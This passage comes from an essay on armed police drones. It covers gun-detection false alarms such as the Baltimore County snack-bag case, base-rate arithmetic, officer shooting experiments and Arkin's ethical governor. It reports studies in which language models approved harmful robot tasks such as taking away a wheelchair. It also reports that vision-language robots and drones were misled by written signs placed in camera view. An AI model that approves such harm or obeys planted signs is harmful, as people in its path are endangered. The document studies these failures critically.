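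But that benefit depends on the drone replacing guns, and police may instead use a precise, less-lethal weapon where they would otherwise have used less force or none. The research that Friedman and colleagues review is mixed. A Chicago study suggests that overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns, although force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the Tasers were not assigned at random, so the more aggressive officers may have been the first to carry them. In the illustration above, 10% more shots with the same share of wrong choices would mean 110 wrongly chosen people, and the more precise weapon would hit about 105 of them.

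## Can present AI systems tell a threat from a harmless situation?

Present AI systems can often detect a gun that is clearly visible on camera. There is far less evidence that they can tell whether the person holding it means any harm.

Most of the public record on gun detection comes from American schools. Hundreds of school buildings probably use some form of AI weapons detection, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A police drone would need similar software to identify what someone is holding.

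### How a camera system finds a gun

ROC (2026), a company that sells gun-detection software, describes five steps:

1. The software takes live video from cameras the customer already owns.
2. A model trained on images of guns searches the frames and draws a box round anything that looks like one.
3. The model gives each box a confidence score, and the software discards those below a set threshold.
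4. If a score passes the threshold, the software sends an alert by text, email or a link to another security system.
5. A person looks at the picture and decides what to do.

If the threshold score for an alert is too low, staff get alerts about phones and tools, and if it is too high, the software misses real guns. The score measures how closely part of an image resembles the guns the model learned from, not how dangerous anyone is.

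Guns are hard to find on video because they are small, often half hidden and easily confused with other objects. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists poor footage and changing light as further difficulties. Looking at the person's body as well as the object might help, and *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) takes this approach.

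Companies also differ in how much they rely on people to check doubtful images. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says it tries to resolve doubts in software before sending an alert, while other systems leave more images for people to check. Its rival ZeroEyes (2026) sends images to its own operations centre, where military and police veterans decide whether to alert the police.

### The snack packet in Baltimore County

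Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert's software in 2023 and had it in every school by the spring of 2024. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he finished a bag of Doritos and put the bag in his pocket. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

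- **7:04 p.m.** The software sent an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a school-safety official with the county police looked at the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

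The principal did not notice that the alert had been cancelled until after police had cleared the grounds. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators thought that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message.

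Allen and three friends have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert, among others. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes their allegations. They say eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They also allege that one officer said "It's the Omnilert" when the search found nothing, and that another thanked them for not running away. A false alarm like this could escalate if a frightened boy ran, because flight is one of the factors in *Graham* and would give officers a reason for force that did not exist before they came.

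People corrected the software's mistake within about two minutes, but police were still sent because the principal passed on the alert without the cancellation. The alert's uncertainty wasn't passed on either. The software had flagged an object that might be a gun, but the officers went to find a suspicious person with a weapon.

A company spokesperson blamed the software's error on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Neither explanation suggests that the software analysed what the boys had been doing or whether anyone nearby seemed afraid of them.

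The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. For example, a dark object in a dark hand may be harder to see in poor light. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test this, but the Banner's account of the findings mentions no such comparison.

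The reviewers in Baltimore County got the answer right, but they needed at least a minute. The Taser drone described earlier fires unless an officer cancels within five seconds, so given the same alert, it would have shot Allen before the reviewers reached their answer.

Mithril Defense, a private company based in Texas, is already combining gun detection with armed drones in schools, though a person decides whether to use force. It keeps drones with pepper gel in boxes on school ceilings (DroneXL, *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways*, 2026). A panic button or a camera that detects a weapon can activate them. Pilots in Austin then take over and aim to reach an attacker within 15 seconds. A false alarm cannot release the gel by itself, but the pilot would start with a report of a weapon and have only seconds to find out that it was wrong.

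### Other false alarms and missed guns

A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes's system identified a clarinet as a gun. The company's analysts are supposed to catch such mistakes, but that check apparently failed, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. If the student was pretending to hold a gun, the system may have identified the pose correctly but wrongly treated the situation as a threat.

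A Pennsylvania high school switched off an AI weapons detector in November 2026 because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026). The school had agreed to help train the system, so some mistakes were to be expected.

Software also misses guns. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before he killed himself. Omnilert's gun-detection system was running, but the company says the gun was never in view of a camera with detection switched on.

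One of the few tests not run by a vendor is now old. In August 2022 a school district, EUSD, had officers carry guns past its cameras and reported the results in *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*. One car-park camera produced no detections, although an officer held up a pistol well within the advertised range. Another produced only two while an officer walked around with a rifle for a long time. A lobby camera produced seven, but the tester had expected many more.

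AI systems have also had successes. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose AI system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, real and fake. But these counts cannot give an accuracy rate without the numbers of missed guns and false alarms.

The US government has an official benchmark for face recognition but none for finding guns on video, as the company ROC acknowledges. ROC advises buyers not to accept vendors' accuracy figures without question. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

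### Why most alarms are false when guns are rare

Even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if it looks at enough harmless scenes. The share of alarms that are real is:

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

where

real alarms = scenes with a gun × detection rate

false alarms = harmless scenes × false alarm rate

Suppose a detector catches 99% of guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless scenes. The table below shows how it would perform on a million scenes. Both rates and the numbers of guns in the table are invented.

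| How common guns are | Guns caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scene in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 scene in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 scene in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 scene in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but once guns appear in fewer than about one scene in 1,000, most of its alarms are false. In the last row, 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

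Baltimore's city schools, a separate district from the county's, are an extreme real example. Their walk-through scanners, used instead of cameras, process 14,000 entries each morning. About 30% of entries trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, which is some 4,200 alerts a day. Nearly all come from things like laptops and drink cans, and the scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. A school official suggested that the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons in, which may be true. The errors are tolerable mainly because each one leads to a bag search rather than a Taser shock.

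The county's camera system is much more selective. According to The Baltimore Banner, it has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the others may have been correct, since a real gun on a police officer's belt might also set off an alert. If the software judged one scene per minute from each of the county's 9,500 cameras for ten hours a day, it would judge 5.7 million scenes daily, and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 5,700 false alarms every day. On that assumption, the county's software makes far fewer mistakes per scene than the detector in the table, even though nearly all its alerts required no call to the police.

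False alarms are less of a problem for a drone that flies only to reported emergencies. If police sent it to 1,000 calls about a person with a gun, and there really was a gun at 200 of them, the same detector would catch 198 of the guns and raise about one false alarm.

That is probably too optimistic, because people make such calls when they have seen something that looks like a gun. The harmless scenes would include many lighters, phones and toys. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise 80 false alarms alongside the 198 real ones, so almost three alarms in ten would be false. A department that tested its software on ordinary street scenes would not discover the problem.

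### From seeing a gun to reading a situation

Even a perfect gun detector would settle only what the person is holding, which is one of the eight judgements set out earlier. To make the other seven, a machine would need something closer to a general understanding of people and situations. The most likely candidates today are language models, which answer questions in text, and vision-language models, which can also interpret images.

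Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) came fairly close to testing threat recognition in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. They showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude real videos from home security cameras and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models nearly always said there was no crime or gave an unclear answer, although 39% of the videos showed a crime. Yet they recommended calling the police for between 20% and 45% of the videos.

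The models' advice on whether to call the police was only loosely connected to their descriptions of the scene. It can make sense to call the police without being sure of a crime, but such a loose connection would be a serious fault in a system that used force, because the legal test is whether the facts known at the time justified the decision.

Some models also recommended calling the police less often for videos from mostly white neighbourhoods, even though they weren't given the videos' locations. The skin tone of the people on screen made no significant difference. A fair assessment would compare these results with the racial bias in officers' own decisions, discussed in "How well do people judge, at the scene and at a screen?"

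*VIGNETTE* (2025) tested the more basic ability to recognise who is in a picture and what they are doing. The three models, versions of LLaVA, Llama and DeepSeek, were generally more accurate about people from socially dominant groups. They did well with people described as athletic or healthy and much worse with disabled people and people who wear glasses. They also did badly with Sikhs, even when a turban gave a visible clue. There were exceptions to the pattern, since the models also did poorly with Germans and clean-shaven people.

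None of this involved threats or force, but a system that misreads what someone is doing has little chance of judging what they intend. It could, for example, misread a disabled man's reach for a crutch as a reach for a weapon.

The most direct test of police knowledge used only text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) turned official Korean police manuals into 75 questions of the kind an officer might think through before a shift. They gave the questions to GPT-4, Gemini and Claude and compared the replies with answers taken from the manuals, with both scored from 1 to 5. The manual answers averaged 3.88 overall, compared with 3.06 for Gemini, 2.83 for Claude and 2.69 for GPT-4.

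The models fell furthest behind the manual answers on facts and reasoning. For factual accuracy, the manual answers scored 4.15 and the models scored between 2.60 and 2.98, though the models' answers were almost as readable. In one case, the models' replies contained no factual errors but left out the required procedure and any warning about unlawful arrest, so an officer who followed them could break the law.

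The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, however, because they had to answer without the manuals. The test therefore partly measured whether they had memorised Korean police procedure. No officers took it under the same conditions, and many might also have scored below the manuals. The automated judges agreed only moderately with the police experts. The questions concerned preparation for duty, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could decide when to fire a Taser.

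Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked language models which tasks would be acceptable for a robot to carry out. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and most accepted taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The models gave written answers and did not control a physical robot. Even so, the results suggest that a model used in a police drone may fail to recognise a harmful instruction when nobody has labelled it as harmful.

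### How much faster progress could change

Several of these failures involved systems that are weak or old by the standards of AI, so they are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now, and even poorer evidence of what systems could do in five years. The school district's test of Omnilert dates from 2022. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and has had several successors. The models in *VIGNETTE* are small, with between 4.5 and 11 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the leading models are more capable. Undark reports that gun-detection algorithms have also become faster and more accurate and raise fewer false alarms than earlier versions.

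Better engineering could also remove some causes of error without more intelligent models. Lee and colleagues withheld the police manuals, but a real system could look them up. It could also combine the video with the dispatcher's notes, which could show that football practice had just ended. In Baltimore County, the police might have stayed away if the software had withdrawn the original alert from every phone when the reviewers cancelled it.

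A second look could help even more. If the detector in the table had to flag a scene twice before raising an alarm, and its errors on the two looks were independent, false alarms would fall from one in 1,000 harmless scenes to one in a million. If one scene in 100,000 contains a gun, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 1% to about 91%, and the detector would still catch 98% of the guns.

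Successive frames are not independent evidence, because a bag that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next, when the light and the angle have hardly changed. A drone can fly round and film the object from the other side, which a camera on a wall cannot do, so a second image from a drone would be more useful. It would still not help much with a toy gun, which looks like a gun from every side.

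So there are good reasons to expect better recognition of objects, and perhaps of situations. But general progress is a poor guide to any particular police task. Lee and colleagues point out that language models had already passed the American bar exam, yet the models in their test did badly on police procedure. To find out how well today's models judge threats, someone would have to test them on the decisions that police face. The section "Is the lack of judgement a fault to be fixed or a limit of principle?" covers whether better models could eventually acquire the judgement that force requires.

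### What a valid test would need

The test should use whole police encounters, including the emergency call, the sound and the earlier events as well as the picture. The earlier example of the man outside the shop would be suitable. The system would have to output the action it would take at each moment, including when it would stop, and trained officers should face the same scenes to provide a comparison.

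It would also need agreed answers, which are hard to produce. A test of gun detection can check whether the object was a gun. The legal test in *Graham* rules out that kind of hindsight, so force may have been reasonable against someone holding a phone and unreasonable against someone who turned out to have a gun. Experts would have to decide the answers using only what could have been known at the time.

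Those experts will sometimes disagree, as the Supreme Court justices did over the shooting in *Garner*. A test that leaves out every disputed scene will contain only the easy ones. It would be better to keep the disputed scenes, record how the experts split, and check whether the system at least avoids choices that almost all of them reject.

Showing that a system rarely makes mistakes takes a very large test. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A system would have to handle about 30,000 harmless encounters without a mistake to show that it would wrongly use force in fewer than one in 10,000. A perfect record on 75 questions, the number Lee and colleagues used, would rule out only error rates above 4%.

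Finally, some of the people in the test should be trying to fool the system. A man might hide a gun under a coat or pretend to surrender, and a hoax caller might report a harmless neighbour as a gunman. Machines can also be fooled in ways that would not work on an officer. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues misled robots and drones guided by vision-language models by placing written signs in view of the camera. Testers would have to keep looking for new tricks, since people on the street would too.

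None of the tests described here meets all these conditions. Lee and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that policing had no datasets of gold-standard answers, so they built their own from manuals.

Much of the work could begin with unarmed drones. A police department could run the software on video from its ordinary camera drones and record when the software would have used force, with no officer acting on the result. At the rate Dallas flies missions, collecting 30,000 missions would take about three years, and several departments together could do it faster. Real missions would supply plenty of harmless scenes but few gunmen, so actors would have to stage the dangerous scenes. The recordings would also not show how people behave when a drone gives them orders or points a weapon at them.

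## How well do people judge, at the scene and at a screen?

In simulator tests, police officers judge threats fairly well when they have accurate information and badly when they have been misled. Researchers know much less about how officers would judge threats from a screen, because police have seldom used armed drones. The cases for and against remote operators therefore rely on evidence from unarmed flights and military experience, and on argument.

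### What officers expect to see

Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes an experiment by Paul Taylor, a researcher and former police officer, on how a dispatcher's words affect the decision to shoot. About 300 serving officers from 18 agencies, with an average of 11 years in the job, stood one at a time in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol. They all heard a report of a possible trespasser walking round a house and looking in at the windows. A hundred officers heard nothing more. Half of the others also heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

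The screen showed a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a gun or a phone at the officer. The table shows how often officers shot the man with the phone.

| What the dispatcher said he was holding | Officers who shot him by mistake |
|---|---|
| A gun | 62% |
| Nothing said | 28% |
| A phone | 6% |

Each figure comes from only about 50 officers, so 6% is about three people, but the differences are too large to be explained by chance. When the man pulled out a gun, every officer fired, whatever the dispatcher had said. Taylor noticed that the officers who expected a phone fired much later, so a false reassurance could also get an officer killed.

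The error rates don't apply to real encounters, because Taylor chose a gesture that looks like drawing a gun and the officers had only a moment to decide. The comparison between the groups is more useful, because real officers often have this kind of information before they arrive. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac estimate from a Guardian database that officers had information about whether the person was armed in 55% of police shootings. Some of that information is wrong. The director of a Michigan dispatch centre told them that callers sometimes invent a weapon to make the police come faster.

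In November 2014 an officer responded to a report of a Black male on some swings who was pointing a gun at people. The officer shot Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice was 12 and had an airsoft pistol, a replica that fires plastic pellets.

An alert from a gun detector could mislead officers just as a dispatcher can. The police who came for Taki Allen in Baltimore County expected a person with a weapon, much like the officers in Taylor's 62% group.

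### Race and the decision to shoot

Most experiments on race use a computer task that the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues introduced in 2002. People see pictures of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects, and press a "shoot" or "don't shoot" button. Under time pressure, untrained people shoot Black men more often than white men, whether or not the men are armed. With more time, the bias shows up mainly in speed, as people are faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to press "don't shoot" for unarmed Black men than for unarmed white men.

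Police officers do better. Correll's team found no racial bias in officers' errors, although officers under time pressure still tend to show it in their reaction times. Johnson and colleagues also found no bias in the final decisions of the officers they tested. In their model, people start out leaning towards or against shooting, then gather evidence until they have enough to act. A man's race affected how untrained people read the evidence, but for officers it affected only the initial leaning. When the researchers told people the man's race beforehand, the bias in their decisions disappeared.

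James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, object that pressing buttons is a poor imitation of police work. In the computer task, a person must press a button to hold fire, whereas an officer can do nothing. A still picture also leaves out the suspect's behaviour, which officers rely on heavily.

Researchers tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, with life-size films and real handguns converted to fire infrared light. The officers could talk to the people on the screen, who were played by professional actors. Over 1,517 scenarios, they shot unarmed white suspects in 54 of 387 cases (14%) and unarmed Black suspects in two of 274 (under 1%). They also took about 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. Yet 96% of the same officers associated Black faces with weapons in a separate test of quick associations, in which people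 sort faces and objects by pressing keys. Officers' scores on that test did not predict whom they shot.

James and colleagues think officers hesitate because they fear the legal and social consequences of shooting a Black person. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The films of Black and white suspects were closely matched but had different actors. If a few of the white actors looked more alarming, that could account for many of the 54 mistakes. The officers were also volunteers from one department, and 76 of the 80 were white.

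Records of real shootings don't settle the disagreement. James and colleagues cite Fachner and Carter's study of Philadelphia police, which found that officers who shot unarmed Black people were more likely to have mistaken an object or movement for a threat than officers who shot unarmed people of other races. Other studies of shooting records find no effect of race once they allow for local rates of violent crime. The records often leave out how the person was behaving, so it is hard to separate the effect of race from the effect of everything else the officer saw.

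The size and even the direction of the bias seem to depend on the test. The language models that watched home security videos also showed bias on one measure but not on another. These results can't establish whether officers or machines are more biased, because they judged different scenes.

### Fear, and the chance to wait

Supporters of remote force argue that frightened officers shoot people whom a calm person would not. Scherer (2016), in *Op-ed*, a commentary on the Dallas bomb robot, says officers who believe they are in danger can panic or overreact, and suggests this may have happened when police killed Philando Castile. Neither a machine nor an officer controlling a drone from a safe room has that reason to shoot.

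The best evidence for this argument is about time rather than panic. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of police cadets, describes an experiment in which suspects who started with their guns pointing at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise them, aim and fire. Officers whose guns were already aimed at the suspect took 380 milliseconds to fire back. So even a calm officer who waits to be sure may be shot first.

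Some wrongful shootings don't come from bad judgement in the ordinary sense. If an officer could be killed by waiting half a second, she may reasonably shoot when there is a 30% chance that the person has a gun, and she will be wrong in 70% of such cases. Putting her out of danger would change that calculation in a way that training her to be calmer would not.

Waiting also seems to improve the decision. Johnson and colleagues report that when people had longer to respond in the computer task, they gathered more evidence before deciding. A drone operator could use the extra seconds to look at the man's hand from another angle or check whether anyone nearby is running away from him.

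Some evidence from real policing also suggests that safer officers use less force. Enemark (2021), in *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing*, cites Northern Ireland, where police used drastically less force after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls, though other changes in policing at the time may also have contributed. These officers still stood in front of the people they were policing, so the example is a better argument for protective equipment than for drones.

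Some officers at the scene already wait before shooting, which counts against the fear argument. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites research on Norwegian police, who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until the threat became an actual attack. Waiting exposed them to danger they might have avoided, but it suggests that police can learn restraint without leaving the scene.

Taylor's officers were also safe, since the man they faced was on a screen. Yet most of those whom the dispatcher had led to expect a gun shot him, though he was holding a phone. Taylor had asked them to decide as if their lives were at stake, whereas a drone operator would know that hers was not. But a false report from the dispatcher could mislead her too, even though she was safe.

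And, as the example of the man outside the shop showed, an operator can afford to wait only while nobody else is in danger.

### What a remote operator can see

A camera drone can correct a mistaken report before armed officers arrive. On 14 January 2026, police in Everett, Washington, answered a call about a man pointing what looked like a gun at passers-by. My Everett News' *Everett Police Share Drone Footage of Man Threatening People* (2026) reports that the drone arrived just before the officers, and that its operator could confirm that the object was a lighter.

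In Taylor's study, officers who expected a gun were ten times as likely to shoot the man with the phone as officers who expected a phone. This suggests that an unarmed drone could prevent many of these mistakes if its operator can correct what officers expect to see.

A better-known case, from Redmond, Washington, is less clear because two accounts of it differ. A caller reported three teenage boys in ski masks who seemed to be pointing guns at people and cars. Axon's *How Redmond PD built a 2-minute drone response program*, a customer story on the company's website, says that the drone crew identified the weapons as airsoft guns, which "dramatically changed" how officers approached. According to KIRO 7's *Police use drone to help stop teens with airsoft guns*, a local news report based on what the police said, the pilot saw one boy carrying "what looked like a rifle", which he later dropped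 in a flower bed, and police found out afterwards that the guns were replicas.

The local report is probably more reliable, because Axon sells the drone system and a realistic replica is hard to recognise from the air. If it is right, the pilot's description did not correct the false report of a rifle and may have reinforced it, since officers now had a second source. The drone still helped, because the pilot could follow the boys and see that one of them had dropped his gun. Officers took all three into custody safely and released them to their parents.

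The two cases involve different kinds of mistake. With a good enough camera, an operator can tell a lighter from a gun by sight, but a replica looks like the real thing, so the operator has to judge from behaviour and context, such as how the boys act when someone walks past. The drone in Redmond gave the police time to do that, and a weapon on the drone would have given them a reason to stop watching early.

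These are also the cases that police departments and companies choose to publicise. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, a 2022 review, found no systematic, independently validated evaluations of how well police drones work. A useful study would also count the calls in which an operator described a harmless object as a weapon.

### What a remote operator misses

The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that an officer at the scene will generally know more about dangers and opportunities to calm things down than one "miles away looking at a laptop screen". It offers no study to support this, and the Everett case is a counterexample. But the claim is more convincing for some judgements than for others.

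A drone's camera shows objects, distances and who else is nearby, but someone watching the screen is much less able than someone at the scene to hear what a person mutters, smell alcohol, or notice that a person's eyes don't follow a moving hand. Those clues mostly help in judging intentions, which is already the hardest part of the decision. Being at the scene doesn't ensure that an officer reads them correctly. Someone standing next to Dethorne Graham might have realised that he was ill, but the officer who stood there decided that he was drunk.

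Enemark asks whether a "tele-present" officer, his term for the person at a drone's controls, could satisfy the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution. His answer depends on the situation. If a lone sniper is firing on a crowd from a tall building, using an armed drone would probably be necessary and proportionate, because the threat is obvious and nobody else is near him. With a hostage-taker, an officer at the scene can judge better than a remote one whether force is needed, and can talk to him and accept his surrender at once. With a suspected suicide bomber in a crowd, an officer at the scene can watch his behaviour closely and get near him less conspicuously than a drone can.

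He is also concerned about the choice of force. Officers most often use their hands, for example to push someone back or hold an arm. A drone can't do that or handcuff anyone, so the mildest force its operator can use is a weapon it carries, such as a Taser or pepper spray. If a drunk man won't leave a doorway, an officer could take him by the elbow, while a drone operator could shout at him through a loudspeaker or shoot him with a Taser.

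Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, told a General Assembly committee in October 2014 that an armed drone under remote control can hardly "use the minimum force required by the circumstances", as Common Dreams reported. In his written report, he added that police may see the label "less lethal" on a weapon and fail to ask whether they are using more force than they need.

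Heyns put this too strongly if he meant that a drone can never use the least force that would work. Against Enemark's sniper, police might otherwise use a rifle, and a drone with a Taser would then be milder. Heyns's warning applies best to everyday calls, where an officer would often need no weapon. It applies less when the drone supports officers nearby, who can still use their hands.

Delay is a further problem, because the video takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to return. Suppose this adds 300 milliseconds, an invented figure, to the 380 that officers needed in the experiment. The operator could not stop a man from firing the first shot, but neither could the officers. The delay does more harm when force should stop. If a man drops his gun and raises his hands just as the operator decides to fire, the command may reach the drone after he has surrendered.

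### A rule for equal judgement

Enemark (2023) later turned his concerns into a rule in *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics*. He proposes that police should use an armed drone only if its operator can assess a threat as well as an armed officer at the scene could, and he calls this the Equal Assessor principle.

The test is sensible, but his explanation of it goes further. He says that following the principle would mean using armed drones only where police physically cannot put an officer at the scene. In Everett, the operator could assess the threat at least as well as the officers who were about to arrive, so an armed drone would satisfy the principle. His explanation would still rule one out, because officers could get there.

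The explanation is also hard to reconcile with another of his principles, which allows a lethal weapon on a drone only as part of a plan in which officers at the scene try other measures first. Both can hold in a case like the sniper, where officers can surround the building but not reach the upper floor. Few police calls are like that, so the code would allow very little use of armed drones.

Whatever its exact scope, the Equal Assessor principle makes a testable claim. A police department that wanted to arm a drone would have to show that its operators judge as well through the camera as its officers do in person.

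### Does distance make people care less?

Critics also worry that people find it easier to hurt someone they see only on a screen. EFF says a remote officer might have less empathy, and *Killer police robots and AI drones will further distance us* (Speed, 2016) raises the same worry by comparison with military drones.

The evidence from military drone crews is indirect, and it doesn't clearly support the worry. *'Drones for good'*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, sums up the military research as showing that operators face less physical risk but more psychological and moral harm, because they see their targets in such detail. Enemark notes in his code that a drone's camera can lead an operator to see a distant target as a person and be less willing to kill. He adds that commanders and colleagues watching the same video can put the operator under great pressure to go ahead.

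A military drone crew may watch the same person for hours or days, which gives them time to see him as a father or a neighbour, whereas a police operator may see a stranger from above for only two minutes. Military crews also kill under the laws of war, which allow much more force than police may use.

The Dutch study is more relevant because it concerns police. The officers felt distant from "real" operations and from their profession's central values, but they remained strongly committed to those values. The study is based on how officers describe their work, so it can't show whether distance would change a decision to use force. On this evidence, emotional distance is a reason to monitor operators carefully, but it is a weaker objection than the missing sound and options. Departments might also use force more often if it were easy and safe, a question for the section "Is it enough that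 a person makes every decision to use force?"

### Comparing machines with real people

None of the experiments described here had officers judge the same scenes in person and through a drone's camera. The Spokane simulator could be adapted for this. Researchers would film each scene both at eye level and from above, give half the officers a handgun and the other half a drone's controls, and let the second group move back and wait. They could add a video delay, remove the sound or supply a false dispatch report to see which causes the most mistakes, and they could give a machine the same test.

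The result would depend heavily on which officers the machine was compared with. Suppose a machine wrongly fired in 10% of Taylor's phone scenes. It would be far better than officers who had heard that the man had a gun, and clearly better than officers who had heard nothing about a weapon. It would probably be slightly worse than officers with the right information. Someone who compared it with an officer who never makes a mistake would reject it in all three cases.

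The machine would also be limited to the information it actually received. If its software read the dispatcher's notes, a false report of a gun might mislead it as badly as it misled the officers. A remote operator could then be misled by both the report and a label on the screen that marks the man as armed. The section "What does a human in the loop add, and when does it fail?" covers the tendency to accept such labels, called automation bias.

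For most calls, an armed drone should probably be compared with officers who have a camera drone overhead. Many American police departments already have camera drones, which give officers at the scene much of the remote operator's better view while they can still hear, use their hands and accept a surrender. An armed drone would have to do better than these officers, whether a person or a machine decides when it fires. It is most likely to do so when someone is already shooting and no officer can reach him in time.

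## Is the lack of judgement a fault to be fixed or a limit of principle?

Some objections to machine judgement are about how well machines perform, so better technology could resolve them. Others would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than any officer. Philosophers and roboticists developed most of these arguments with war in mind, and some are stronger when applied to policing while others are weaker.

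### A machine bound by rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known defender of the view that machines could use force more ethically than people. Schieman, summarising Arkin's case in the journal *Existenz*, writes that robots would not feel anger, fear or frustration, that they could carry better sensors, and that engineers could program them to be more cautious about harming bystanders. Arkin's robot also could not use self-defence to excuse harm to bystanders.

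To keep such a robot within the law, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. As Communications of the ACM describes it, the governor uses a form of logic to determine whether people have given the robot an obligation to attack and whether any prohibition stands in the way. The prototype works roughly as follows:

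1. The robot's sensors identify a possible target and give a figure for how certain the identification is. If the figure is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
2. The governor turns what the robot knows into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
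4. It looks for an obligation. The absence of a prohibition is not enough, because some order must also require the attack.
5. It takes the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries another weapon, and if none will do, it blocks the attack.
6. It releases the weapon, or reports which rule prevented the attack.

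The robot can choose and attack a target without anyone's confirmation, so it is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. A separate component lets a person stop an attack, and Arkin says a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" because people give the robot its mission.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected a bombing position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The team invented the figures for the weapons and for acceptable harm, and assumed that the robot could identify its targets correctly. The demonstrations therefore show that software can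 apply rules to facts it is given, but they did not test whether it can establish those facts itself.

Police law would be harder to encode. The governor could find the hospital and the cemetery on a map, but it could not look up whether force is reasonable under *Graham*, a test the Supreme Court said could not be applied mechanically. The fourth step, looking for an order, also has no good equivalent, because police law mostly permits force and rarely requires it. A police governor would instead have to work out whether talking or waiting would succeed with the particular person involved.

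Schieman names three difficulties in following the laws of war, and all of them apply to policing. First, rules differ in kind. A ban on shooting someone who is merely running away works differently from a duty to warn "where feasible". Second, the meaning of a word depends on the setting, so a man with a kitchen knife is armed in the street but not at a chopping board. Third, whoever applies a rule has to reconcile the decision with similar past cases, and under *Barnes* the relevant facts can include events from well before the moment of the threat.

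A defender of Arkin could reply that police software need not encode the whole legal standard. A department could limit the drone to a small set of clearly lawful shots. For example, it could let the drone fire its Taser only at someone who is shooting at people, when nobody else is within three metres. The drone would hold fire in many cases where the law allows a shot, but it would rarely have to decide a borderline case. Arkin told Robohub that he meant the design to work in other fields, and that his team had already developed a version for health care.

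Another argument for fixed rules is that the values behind the rule of law require automation (MacIntosh, 2016). A drone with one rule would treat two people in the same position alike, whichever officer was on duty, if its sensors worked equally well on everyone. But the argument is most convincing if law consists of unambiguous rules, and MacIntosh also considers the view that it does not.

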